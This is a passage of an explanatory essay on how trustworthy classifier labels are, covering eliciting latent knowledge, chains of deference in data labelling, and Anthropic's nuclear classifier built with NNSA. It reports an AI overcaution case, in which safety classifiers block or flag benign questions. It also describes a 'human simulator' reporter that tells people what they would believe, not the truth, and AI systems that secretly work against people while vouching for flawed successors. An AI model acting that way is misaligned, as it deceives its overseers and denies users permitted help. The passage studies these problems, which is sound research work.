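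In such a case the predictor has, in a sense, information that people lack, because it could not accurately predict the picture from a tampered camera unless its computation somehow reflected the tampering. ARC calls this information latent knowledge. To extract it, engineers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

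Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, and so gives the answer that people ought to believe. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every simple case, so training cannot separate them, and as with the mushrooms, any mistake by the human labellers favours the simulator. They differ only when a plan is too clever for people to see through, which is when people need the answer.

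An obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 gets it right, but would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands. If AI assistants taught the operator more physics, the labels could cover more of these tricks, but the predictor might still pick up facts that people and their assistants could not learn with similar effort.

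Another approach is to reward a trait that an honest reporter would have. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can pass this test too, by using that state to choose randomly among the answers that fit the video.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. The problem arises only if a system has information beyond its labels. A mushroom classifier trained only on photographs and labels may have no latent knowledge about cut death caps, in which case the official needs better data. A large model that had also processed thousands of hospital records might have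 some such knowledge.

### Can any method guarantee the right answer on new cases?

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. Researchers call a closely related task ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses to represent the world. There is an argument that no automatic method could be guaranteed to do this.

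Take the question "Is this mushroom safe to eat?", and suppose it has a right answer for every photograph. Let the easy set, E₀, contain photographs that people can label perfectly. The method receives labelled photographs from E₀ and the inner workings of a predictor, and it returns a reporter that answers "yes" or "no". It must meet two requirements:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may err in the other direction.
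- Generalisation: the reporter answers "yes" for at least one photograph outside the easy set.

Let B₁ be the photographs for which the reporter answers "yes". By the safety requirement, they all show safe mushrooms, so people can add them to the labelled collection without adding an error. The easy set grows to E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁. People then train a new predictor, apply the method to E₁ to get a still larger set E₂, and repeat. By the generalisation requirement, the set can stop growing only once it contains every safe mushroom. If it does stop, "no" is the right answer for everything outside it, and a finite collection of easy photographs would have produced a classifier that makes no mistakes about mushrooms.

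The argument is that a method with both guarantees probably cannot exist, because how a concept should extend to strange new cases depends on what people want from it. If a machine turned a diamond into its exact mirror image, the owner would not mind. But a dog mirrored down to its molecules would look healthy and then starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. A method that extends "healthy" safely must stop before such cases, but examples of ordinary dogs give it no basis for doing so.

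The argument is not a proof. It makes the strong assumption that people can always train another predictor whose inner workings contain what the method needs. It also doesn't show that the process ever reaches its resting point. Each round might add only an old photograph with one more row of blank pixels at the edge, so the set could grow forever without gaining a new species.

Some critics think the repetition is a distraction, because labels that a method derives from the original data cannot add evidence to it. Their simpler version of the argument needs only two possible worlds that agree on all the data and differ about one new case. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both worlds. This version is more convincing, and it shows that data on which the two worlds differ would help, such as a DNA test of the cut death cap.

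A proponent of the original argument objected that the simpler version would also rule out ordinary machine learning. A set of labelled cats and dogs always fits some question other than "cat or dog?", yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs. But ordinary machine learning does not promise that a classifier will never make a mistake, and that promise is much harder to keep. If a method added 100 labels, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, there would be only about a 37 per cent chance that all of them were right. Both versions therefore count against a company that promises an app that will never call a deadly mushroom edible, whatever the forager photographs, but not against the mushroom app, which only claims to be right most of the time on photographs like those in its test.

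### Cases that may have no right answer

The argument also assumes that every case has a right answer, which is doubtful for a concept like "deadly". A mushroom that kills half the people who eat it is deadly, and one that kills one eater in ten million is not, but no particular death rate seems to mark the change. A reporter could answer "unclear" for species in between, and a cautious forager could leave them alone. The reporter would then not need to extend the concept to every case, and the idea of an infallible judge would be somewhat less mysterious.

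Some philosophers think such cases do have an answer. According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, there is an exact death rate at which mushrooms start to be deadly, but nobody can know it. The boundary is determined by how all speakers use the word "deadly", and the word does not apply to cases their use leaves open. Nobody can survey all that use. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would be somewhere else, so anyone who placed it correctly would have been lucky.

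Technology may have weakened part of this case. Companies now hold enormous records of what people say, and machine learning can find patterns in them, so the boundary of a vague word might become knowable. But Williamson also held that nobody knows how patterns of use determine a boundary, and more data would not supply that knowledge. Linguists mostly base theories of meaning on a narrower range of evidence, such as which sentences speakers think contradict each other.

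The dispute over epistemicism affects how the official should interpret a disagreement between two mycologists about a borderline species. If epistemicism is true, one of them is wrong, though no expert can find out which. If it is false, perhaps neither is wrong, and a results table that marks the classifier's answer as an error is incorrect. She can avoid the problem by replacing the vague word "deadly" with a threshold, such as at least one confirmed death, which the mycologists can check against records.

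### What does the output "deadly" mean?

Under the two rules in the mushroom table, the app's output "deadly" might mean that the mushroom is deadly, or that the mycologist would call it deadly. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what the output means in the case of SmartCredit, an invented program that leads a bank to refuse a woman named Lucie a mortgage. They argue that the meaning depends on the program's history and use, and that nobody could discover it by examining the program's calculations, just as nobody could discover whom a speaker means by "Feynman" by looking inside the speaker's head.

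Kripke's account of names does not directly fit SmartCredit, because the program never pointed at anything or intended to use a word as others did. Cappelen and Dever find a more abstract counterpart in training. They propose that the output means "high risk" because trainers scored the program against cases that people had coded as high risk.

Much about what a classifier's output means remains unsettled. Suppose a programmer called Pat assembles the training cases for a program that classifies borrowers, and wrongly labels three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. The program's output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "either high risk or one of A, B and C". If Pat also invents some borrowers, only Pat's opinion makes their labels true, so the output might mean "someone who Pat thinks would be high risk".

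Programs trained with two common scoring formulas, the Brier score and log loss, will make different errors, so their outputs might stand for different properties. Suppose a program lowers its probability that a borrower is high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, when the borrower is in fact high risk. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score and by 50 per cent under log loss. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the interpretation that gives the program's users the most knowledge, which can depend on what those users plan to do with the output.

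People can use a theory of this kind to describe an error, but not to prevent one. If the app labels the cut death cap "edible", its output is false on the first reading and true on the second, but the forager is poisoned either way. The official would do better to decide which question she wants the app to answer and have someone score it against that question.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training until it often disagrees with its original labels. It may have become better than its trainers at finding cancer, settled on a sounder medical category than "cancer", or started tracking some useless feature of blood chemistry. They think no simple application of Kripke's account decides whether its outputs are still about cancer. A hospital would see the same growing disagreement in each case and would need to follow the patients to find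 out which had happened.

### Do language models refer to anything?

A company could also ask a language model to label the mushrooms in words. Some philosophers doubt that the words "death cap" in its output would refer to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) sets out the main positions on this question. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in the text such models receive have histories of use that connect them to things. On this view, a language model inherits the reference of "death cap" much as the official does.

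Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that intentions are needed to settle the meaning of every expression, even an unambiguous one, and that language models have none of the right kind. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that deference still depends on intentions. Sita might repeat a sentence she overheard without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, but then her report gets its meaning from the first speaker's intention. Kripke's account seems to require the borrower to have an intention too. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference, because borrowing requires an intention to use the name as the earlier speaker did.

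This is a serious difficulty for anyone who applies Kripke's account to language models unchanged. It is less serious for a classifier with a fixed list of categories, since the company has already decided what the labels mean. Such a classifier can be wrong without having intentions, just as a thermometer can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a language model's output.

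Rhee thinks both camps picture reference too simply, as a link between one word and one thing. He proposes instead a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections through which speakers settle on the same thing. People's profiles also draw on perception and memory, but a language model has only the traces of human practice in text, which training turns into numerical relations, so any reference it has is derivative. He cites research that found internal features corresponding to particular people and places, but calls this evidence indirect.

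Rhee's account at least suggests testing whether a model keeps death caps apart from similar species and changes its answer when someone corrects it. But a model could pass these tests in conversation and still mislabel a photograph, just as the official can reason about death caps without recognising one. Whether the label is right depends on the mushroom, on where people draw the line in borderline cases, and on which rule the model follows in cases unlike its training data, not on whether the model's words refer.

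### Do models report what they know beyond their labels?

Researchers can test this last point by giving a model poor labels, or none, on questions whose answers they know. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work with "quirky" language models, in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal numbers even when its output was wrong. A model can therefore contain correct information that its output does not reflect.

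Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without human labels. Their program starts with about eight random labels and then adds and revises labels to raise a score:

U = αP − I

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between P and I. The program thus looks for a set of labels that consistently follow a single concept, and the researchers then train the model on those labels. In one test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, while the model was right 80 per cent of the time, as often as when the researchers trained it on the correct labels.

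The method did no better than guessing when the researchers made up a category, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. A model can supply a concept that is already prominent in its training, but it cannot guess a private decision. The mushroom datasets that count species of unknown edibility as poisonous contain such a decision, and someone would have to tell the model about it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a compromise, in which a strong model trains on its own labels where it seems to know the answer and on a weaker labeller's elsewhere. The result then depends on how well the model can judge what it knows.

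A classifier can also learn a prominent concept instead of the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easier questions. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions. This is another case of the qua problem, with "true" and "what this character believes" as the competing kinds. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which may have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Most did poorly at identifying malicious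 computer commands when nearly all the training examples were safe, which suggests they might also miss deadly mushrooms that are rare in the training data.

Harris and colleagues trained a model on flawed feedback but told it how flawed the feedback was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct, and the training rewarded it, to varying degrees, for agreeing with wrong answers. Each example came with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a type that had not appeared in training, the model's accuracy averaged 73.8 per cent, against 51.5 per cent for a model trained the same way without the descriptions. The 73.8 per cent average combines six training runs that worked well and three that failed.

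In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, and descriptions of the slant raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent. The model had scored 82 per cent before the slanted training, so the descriptions only partly reversed the decline. The technique also requires someone to know how unreliable each label is, and the food-safety official usually does not.

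All these researchers had the correct answers, so they could see when a method failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that people will most want such methods where there are no correct answers to compare with, and that a failure there could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

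## What happens to a label as it passes along a chain of deference?

In a chain of deference, each party accepts a label on the word of the party before it. The mycologist who labelled photograph 312 was the only one in the chain to look at the mushroom. The data vendor took the mycologist's word for what the photograph shows, and the company bought its labels from the vendor. The food-safety official, who never meets the mycologist, accepts a table of counts from the company.

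### Good reasons without the evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life was too short to gather it for all of them.

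In Hardwig's analysis, person A has evidence for a claim, meaning facts or arguments that help establish its truth. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or understand it. When the official accepts that photograph 312 shows a death cap, her reasons are about the mycologist's training and care, not the mushroom.

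Hardwig thought that a layperson would usually do worse by judging the matter alone. If the official read about fungi for a weekend and then overruled the mycologist, she would replace a trained opinion with a cruder one. She may still refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the mycologist is biased or dishonest. If experts disagree and she cannot rank them, Hardwig would have her suspend belief or, if she has to decide, admit that her choice has no rational basis.

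B can also check on A by asking another expert, C, as patients do when they ask their own doctor about the local cardiologists. B then relies on C's judgement that A's belief is well founded. Hardwig pointed out that this only extends B's reliance on experts. A chain of any length is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the mycologist never studied photograph 312 and copied its label from a website, whose owner had copied it from another site. Everyone in the chain might have sensible reasons to trust the previous person, yet nobody would have any evidence about the mushroom.

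Experts depend on such chains as much as laypeople do. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that about 50 physicists had spent about 50 person-years collecting the data. The team, he was told, then split into five groups to search more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the type they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the team and not to any of its members.

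### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig also argued that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim. A's evidence supports the claim equally strongly before and after B hears about A, so B's discovery adds nothing to the case. In Hardwig's view, nobody can establish a truth by finding out what other people believe about it.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, called this the "no-evidence thesis" and objected that it conflicts with what Hardwig said about experts. Suppose the mycologist accepts a geneticist's word that two similar mushrooms belong to different species, then tells the official. If an expert's word is not evidence, the mycologist has no evidence for what she tells the official. But Hardwig had argued that the official's trust is rational because the official has good reason to think the mycologist has evidence. Experts rely on one another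 so much that his explanation would fail in a great many of the cases he wanted to defend.

Hardwig could reply that people should defer only on matters that an expert has researched personally. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, answers that outsiders often cannot tell which matters those are. Almassi's simpler solution is to count B's reasons as evidence for B.

Moretti supports this solution with probability theory, in which one fact is evidence for another if learning the first makes the second more probable. Say the official expects 100 of 1,000 photographs to show death caps, and the mycologist recognises 95 per cent of death caps but mistakes 5 per cent of other mushrooms for them. The mycologist would then label 95 photographs of death caps and 45 of other mushrooms "death cap". When the official learns that a photograph has this label, the probability that it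 shows a death cap rises from 10 per cent to 68 per cent.

Moretti's general argument is that an expert's statement makes it more probable that the expert has good evidence, and that the existence of this evidence makes the claim more probable. This does not always mean that the statement supports the claim, but it does if, once someone knows whether the expert has good evidence, hearing the statement gives them no further reason to doubt the claim. Moretti thinks this condition holds in ordinary cases in mathematics and the natural sciences.

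He concedes that Hardwig might have meant evidence for the community as a whole. Hardwig has a point on that reading, because the mycologist learns nothing more about photograph 312 when the official believes her. A label is evidence for the person who receives it, but passing it on produces no new evidence about the mushroom, and careless handling can destroy some of the existing evidence.

### How quickly errors build up

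Suppose that every label is either "deadly" or "edible", and that each link in a chain passes on the correct label with probability p. The first link is the mycologist's reading of the photograph, and later ones might be a typist, the vendor and the company. If a label has probability r of being right when it reaches a link, there are two ways for it to be right afterwards. Either it was right and the link preserved it, or it was wrong and the link accidentally reversed it:

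new r = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives:

new r − ½ = (2p − 1)(r − ½)

Each link therefore multiplies the label's advantage over a coin toss by 2p − 1. The chain begins with the true answer, where r = 1, so after n links the probability that the label is right is:

(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

| Number of links | Label right if p = 0.95 | Label right if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.0% |
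| 2 | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 96.1% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 90.9% |

If a label passes through four links that are each 95 per cent accurate, it has about a one in six chance of being wrong at the end. The result is worse for rare categories. If 100 of 1,000 mushrooms are deadly, 83 of them end up labelled "deadly", but so do 155 edible ones. Only about a third of the "deadly" labels are right.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Real links vary more than this. Copying a file rarely changes anything, but a vendor who has to turn "edible if well cooked" into one of two categories can mislabel every photograph of a species at once. Two errors cancel out only because there are just two labels. If the labels were hundreds of species names, a second mistake would hardly ever restore the right one, and accuracy after four links would be close to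 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent.

One check against the case itself restores the accuracy lost along the chain. If a second mycologist, who is also right 95 per cent of the time, examines the photograph at the end of the chain and replaces the label with her own verdict, the label has a 95 per cent chance of being right, regardless of what happened earlier. Comparing the company's file with the vendor's spreadsheet is cheaper, but it can only repair errors from the last link, which would raise accuracy from 83 per cent to about 86. Checking a sample also repairs little. If a perfect expert corrected a random tenth of the labels, overall accuracy would rise to less than 85 per cent, although the official would then know how bad the rest were. In some fields, such as nuclear weapons, secrecy can rule out even a sample check.

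### Several chains from one source

The official might check three public databases for reassurance and find that all of them list a species as edible. Suppose she initially thought the species was equally likely to be edible or not. If the entries came from three mycologists who had studied the species independently, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the odds in favour of "edible" would be 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. If all three databases had copied one field guide whose author was right 95 per cent of the time, the odds would be only 19 to 1. The entries look the same in both cases, so she has to find out where each database got its information.

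An opinion can add evidence even if its holder did not form it independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman relied on roughly the opposite principle in discussing how novices should weigh disagreeing experts, but David Coady argues that this principle is not generally true. For example, a second mycologist might see the first one's label and accept it unless she notices a clear mistake. If she would catch half of all wrong labels and never reject a right one, her agreement raises the probability that the label is right from 95 to about 97 per cent. Agreement from a fully independent second expert would raise it to 99.7 per cent.

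Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. Two mycologists label a specimen "edible". The third thinks it looks deadly but assumes that the others know better, so she writes "edible" too. The fourth sees three matching labels and has even more reason to agree. Each of them behaves sensibly, but the official never learns that the third mycologist had doubts.

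For this reason, experts, unlike laypeople, may have a duty to think for themselves. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends this ideal for experts against philosophers who would abandon it altogether. A vendor can apply it by hiding earlier labels from later labellers.

### Who is in a labelling chain today?

A developer who needs expert labels often pays a data vendor, which recruits people with relevant knowledge and gives them written guidelines. The guidelines are also part of the chain, because they can contain choices about risk, such as counting species of unknown edibility as poisonous.

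The vendor may then send the same item to several people. *Human In/Off the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, draws on 20 weeks of fieldwork and interviews, including time at an annotation company in China and an AI startup in the United States. Items there went through repeated rounds of labelling, cross-checking and calibration until the labellers converged on a "standard" judgement. The labels then circulated as impersonal data, with no sign that labelling had required interpretation. Calibration can remove careless mistakes, but agreement among people a company has trained to agree is weaker evidence about the item than agreement among independent labellers.

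Vetting experts does not guarantee that they do the labelling themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier, a platform for AI training work. Someone who buys such an account works under another person's name and credentials. The reporters let a seller start registering an account with a Spanish phone number and an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home, and stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Genuine labellers may also lack the time to be careful. In a survey of US data workers by the trade union CWA, more than half of those who received time estimates for their tasks felt that these were often too short for accurate work.

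Some labellers pass the work to a language model. The most detailed recent reports concern people who rate chatbots' answers, for instance by judging whether a reply is too flattering. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, a vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches.

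Workers who use AI against the rules are difficult to catch. The guidelines tell reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look instead for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays *New Scientist* interviews with people who do similar work. One said that only careless workers get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another had used AI against the rules himself, and his employer later promoted him to find others who did. These few accounts show that the practice exists at several companies, but not what share of labels it affects.

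A link can also fail without AI use. A contractor who had worked for several firms told Cox that they sometimes chose answers randomly or deliberately picked the worst. For a yes-or-no label, random choice means p = 0.5, so 2p − 1 is zero. After one such link, the label is no more informative than a coin toss, and later links can recover the information only by going back to the case.

### When a language model drafts the label

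Many organisations let labellers use AI openly. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied experts who extract details of events from news reports. When an AI system suggested details, the experts adopted them 60 per cent of the time, and the help cut their extraction time by 25 per cent. The system was far from able to replace them. The adoption rate suggests that these experts were not simply approving whatever they saw, but it doesn't show how often they adopted something wrong.

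In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how suggestions affect the labels. Their main test used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and 20 possible themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a theme became a label if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw themes that the language model GPT-4 had suggested, as plain text, as text with a note that AI had produced it, or as options already highlighted.

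The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 per cent with them, depending on the format. People who saw suggestions did not work faster, but they felt more confident. Unaided majorities applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while majorities who saw plain-text suggestions applied it to 19.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 as if it were a classifier, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of a classifier's flags that match the reference standard. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels GPT-4 had helped to produce. This is common-source confirmation again, since five people who have all read the same suggestion do not judge independently.

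The participants were crowdworkers and the themes were open to interpretation, so experts with a clear-cut task might resist suggestions better. The suggestions may also have improved some labels by pointing out themes people had missed. But the higher score cannot show that, because GPT-4 influenced the standard the researchers used for scoring.

A language model's errors can also make a good classifier look bad. Makers of large X-ray collections have often used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports, without anyone looking at the images again. Each label therefore depends on both the radiologist's reading of the image and the software's reading of the report. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated 10,000 cases to see what happens when a language model makes mistakes in extracting the labels.

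Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The language model labels all 100 correctly but also gives the disease label to 10 per cent of the 900 healthy patients, adding 90 false labels. If these labels serve as the reference standard, a perfect classifier, which flags only the 100 sick patients, appears to detect just 100 of 190 cases, or 53 per cent. If the language model mislabelled only 5 per cent of healthy patients, the apparent rate would be 69 per cent. (The abstract gives 53 per cent for this case, but the figure fits the first.) For common diseases, the main danger is that the language model labels sick patients healthy, which makes a good classifier appear to raise false alarms.

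AI-Rx, a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel, summarises a paper in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* on how such mistakes arise. A language model may read "no features of malignancy" and label the patient as having a malignancy, because it picks up the medical term and misses the "no". It may also report findings that are not in the text. Someone who can read a report but not a scan can easily test for the first mistake by collecting reports that rule out a disease and counting how many receive the disease label.

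Bad labels can make a classifier look better or worse, depending on whether it shares the mistakes. The simulated classifier did not reproduce the language model's errors, so each one counted against it. A classifier trained on that model's labels could learn to repeat the errors and be scored as correct. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found other problems with training on language models' labels. Small text classifiers trained this way were less accurate than those trained on trusted reference labels, stopped improving earlier and varied more from one training run to the next.

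### AI systems that vouch for their successors

Some AI safety researchers expect a longer chain, in which people trust an AI system to build and test its successor, which then builds and tests the next one. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring to AI systems means letting them do virtually all the work of developing more capable successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. People could not effectively check much of this work, so they would have to rely largely on each system's assessment of its successor.

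By the formula above, such a chain would steadily lose reliability. Redwood Research hopes instead for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems are trustworthy and competent enough to make their successors more so. Which outcome occurs depends on whether systems can correct the faults they inherit. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound system has a 95 per cent chance of producing a sound successor. If a flawed system had a 50 per cent chance of producing a sound one, the probability of a sound system would settle at about 91 per cent. If flawed systems never produced sound successors, it would fall to 60 per cent after ten generations and keep falling.

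Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. It tentatively estimates a chance above 90 per cent that the systems would manage the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate amount of extra time, such as a month. That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the analysis mostly assumes that researchers have separately ruled out systems that secretly work against people. Such a system would not aim to repair the fault, and could vouch for successors that shared it. Consulting several AI systems would help little if they all descended from the same flawed one.

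The proposal therefore favours handing work to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be deceptive. It also allows partial deference, in which people keep the decisions they do not yet trust AI systems to make.

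## Can a classifier be overseen when its labels are secret or illegal to inspect?

A mycologist can re-examine a photograph and correct its label, even if many people have handled the label carelessly. Some overseers can't do this because the law bars them from seeing the cases. Governments classify information about nuclear weapons, and most countries make it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse. Companies still run classifiers for both, using labels from organizations that are allowed to see more.

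### How Anthropic and a US agency built a nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's partners were the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Anthropic could not have written the labels alone, because its staff do not know everything that would bring someone closer to a bomb, and the people who do know are not allowed to tell them.

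The work grew out of red teaming, in which experts test a system by trying to make it misbehave. From April 2024, NNSA staff tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

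NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could give the other real data for a test. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

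| Step | Who did it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Claude | NNSA | NNSA |
| Writing the risk indicators | NNSA | NNSA; Anthropic could read the list but not see what it left out |
| Building the classifier | Anthropic | Anthropic; NNSA saw results on test prompts |
| Writing the test prompts | Anthropic, from NNSA's examples | Both |
| Confirming the labels | NNSA | NNSA; Anthropic could judge the obvious cases |
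| Judging flags on real conversations | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The right-hand column lists no outside body, so a regulator or a rival company has to take the two partners' word for the published percentages.

The weakest point is the list of indicators. Suppose NNSA left out a dangerous topic because even naming it would reveal a secret. The classifier would not screen for that topic, and test prompts modelled on NNSA's examples would probably not include it either. The classifier could then score perfectly on the test despite the gap, and only someone with NNSA's knowledge could notice.

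### What the test results show

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to work out the mix. Let h be the share of prompts that were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of those, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal 5.2 per cent of h:

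0.052h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

About 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 in all, about 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12.

Even a careful reader can confuse false flags with missed harmful conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2 per cent as benign conversations mislabelled as harmful. The difference matters because a false flag takes some of a reviewer's time and intrudes on a user's privacy, whereas a missed conversation could help somebody build a weapon.

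Because the test included only 80 benign prompts, finding no false positives is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 3.7 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance, (1 − 0.037)⁸⁰, of making no mistakes on 80 benign prompts. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 91 to 97 per cent for 220 harmful prompts.

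Both ranges are reliable only if the test prompts resemble real conversations, but Anthropic described the synthetic prompts as clear examples and real traffic as "more complex and surprising". The ranges also depend on Anthropic not having tuned the classifier on the prompts it counted. In its announcement, Anthropic describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement but does not say whether the final figures come from prompts not used in those rounds.

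### Why rare cases make most flags false

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but hardly any of Claude's users are trying to build a nuclear weapon. This difference has a large effect on what a flag means. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of conversations that are harmful, then:

share of flags that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose, for illustration, that users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches about 95. The number of false flags depends on the false positive rate, which the test barely narrowed down:

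| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Chance of no false flags on 80 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 99% |

Even in the bottom row, about half of the flags are false. The classifier would have to pass about 30,000 benign prompts without a single mistake to show that its false-positive rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent. NNSA's experts could hardly label that many by hand. They are needed to measure how many harmful prompts the classifier catches, but they may not be needed to measure false positives, because Anthropic could collect thousands of questions from published textbooks and exam papers on nuclear engineering and count how many the classifier flags.

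Classifiers can raise many unnecessary flags. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, a less capable model takes over. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update, meant to reduce false positives, that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in testing. If the update let few dangerous questions through, most of the earlier flags must have been false. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, says that the cybersecurity classifiers will still block some benign uses because Anthropic wants a wider margin of safety.

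### False flags about the news

When Anthropic ran the nuclear classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, it soon wrongly flagged conversations that only discussed current events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a later step it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context made clear that the conversations were about the news.

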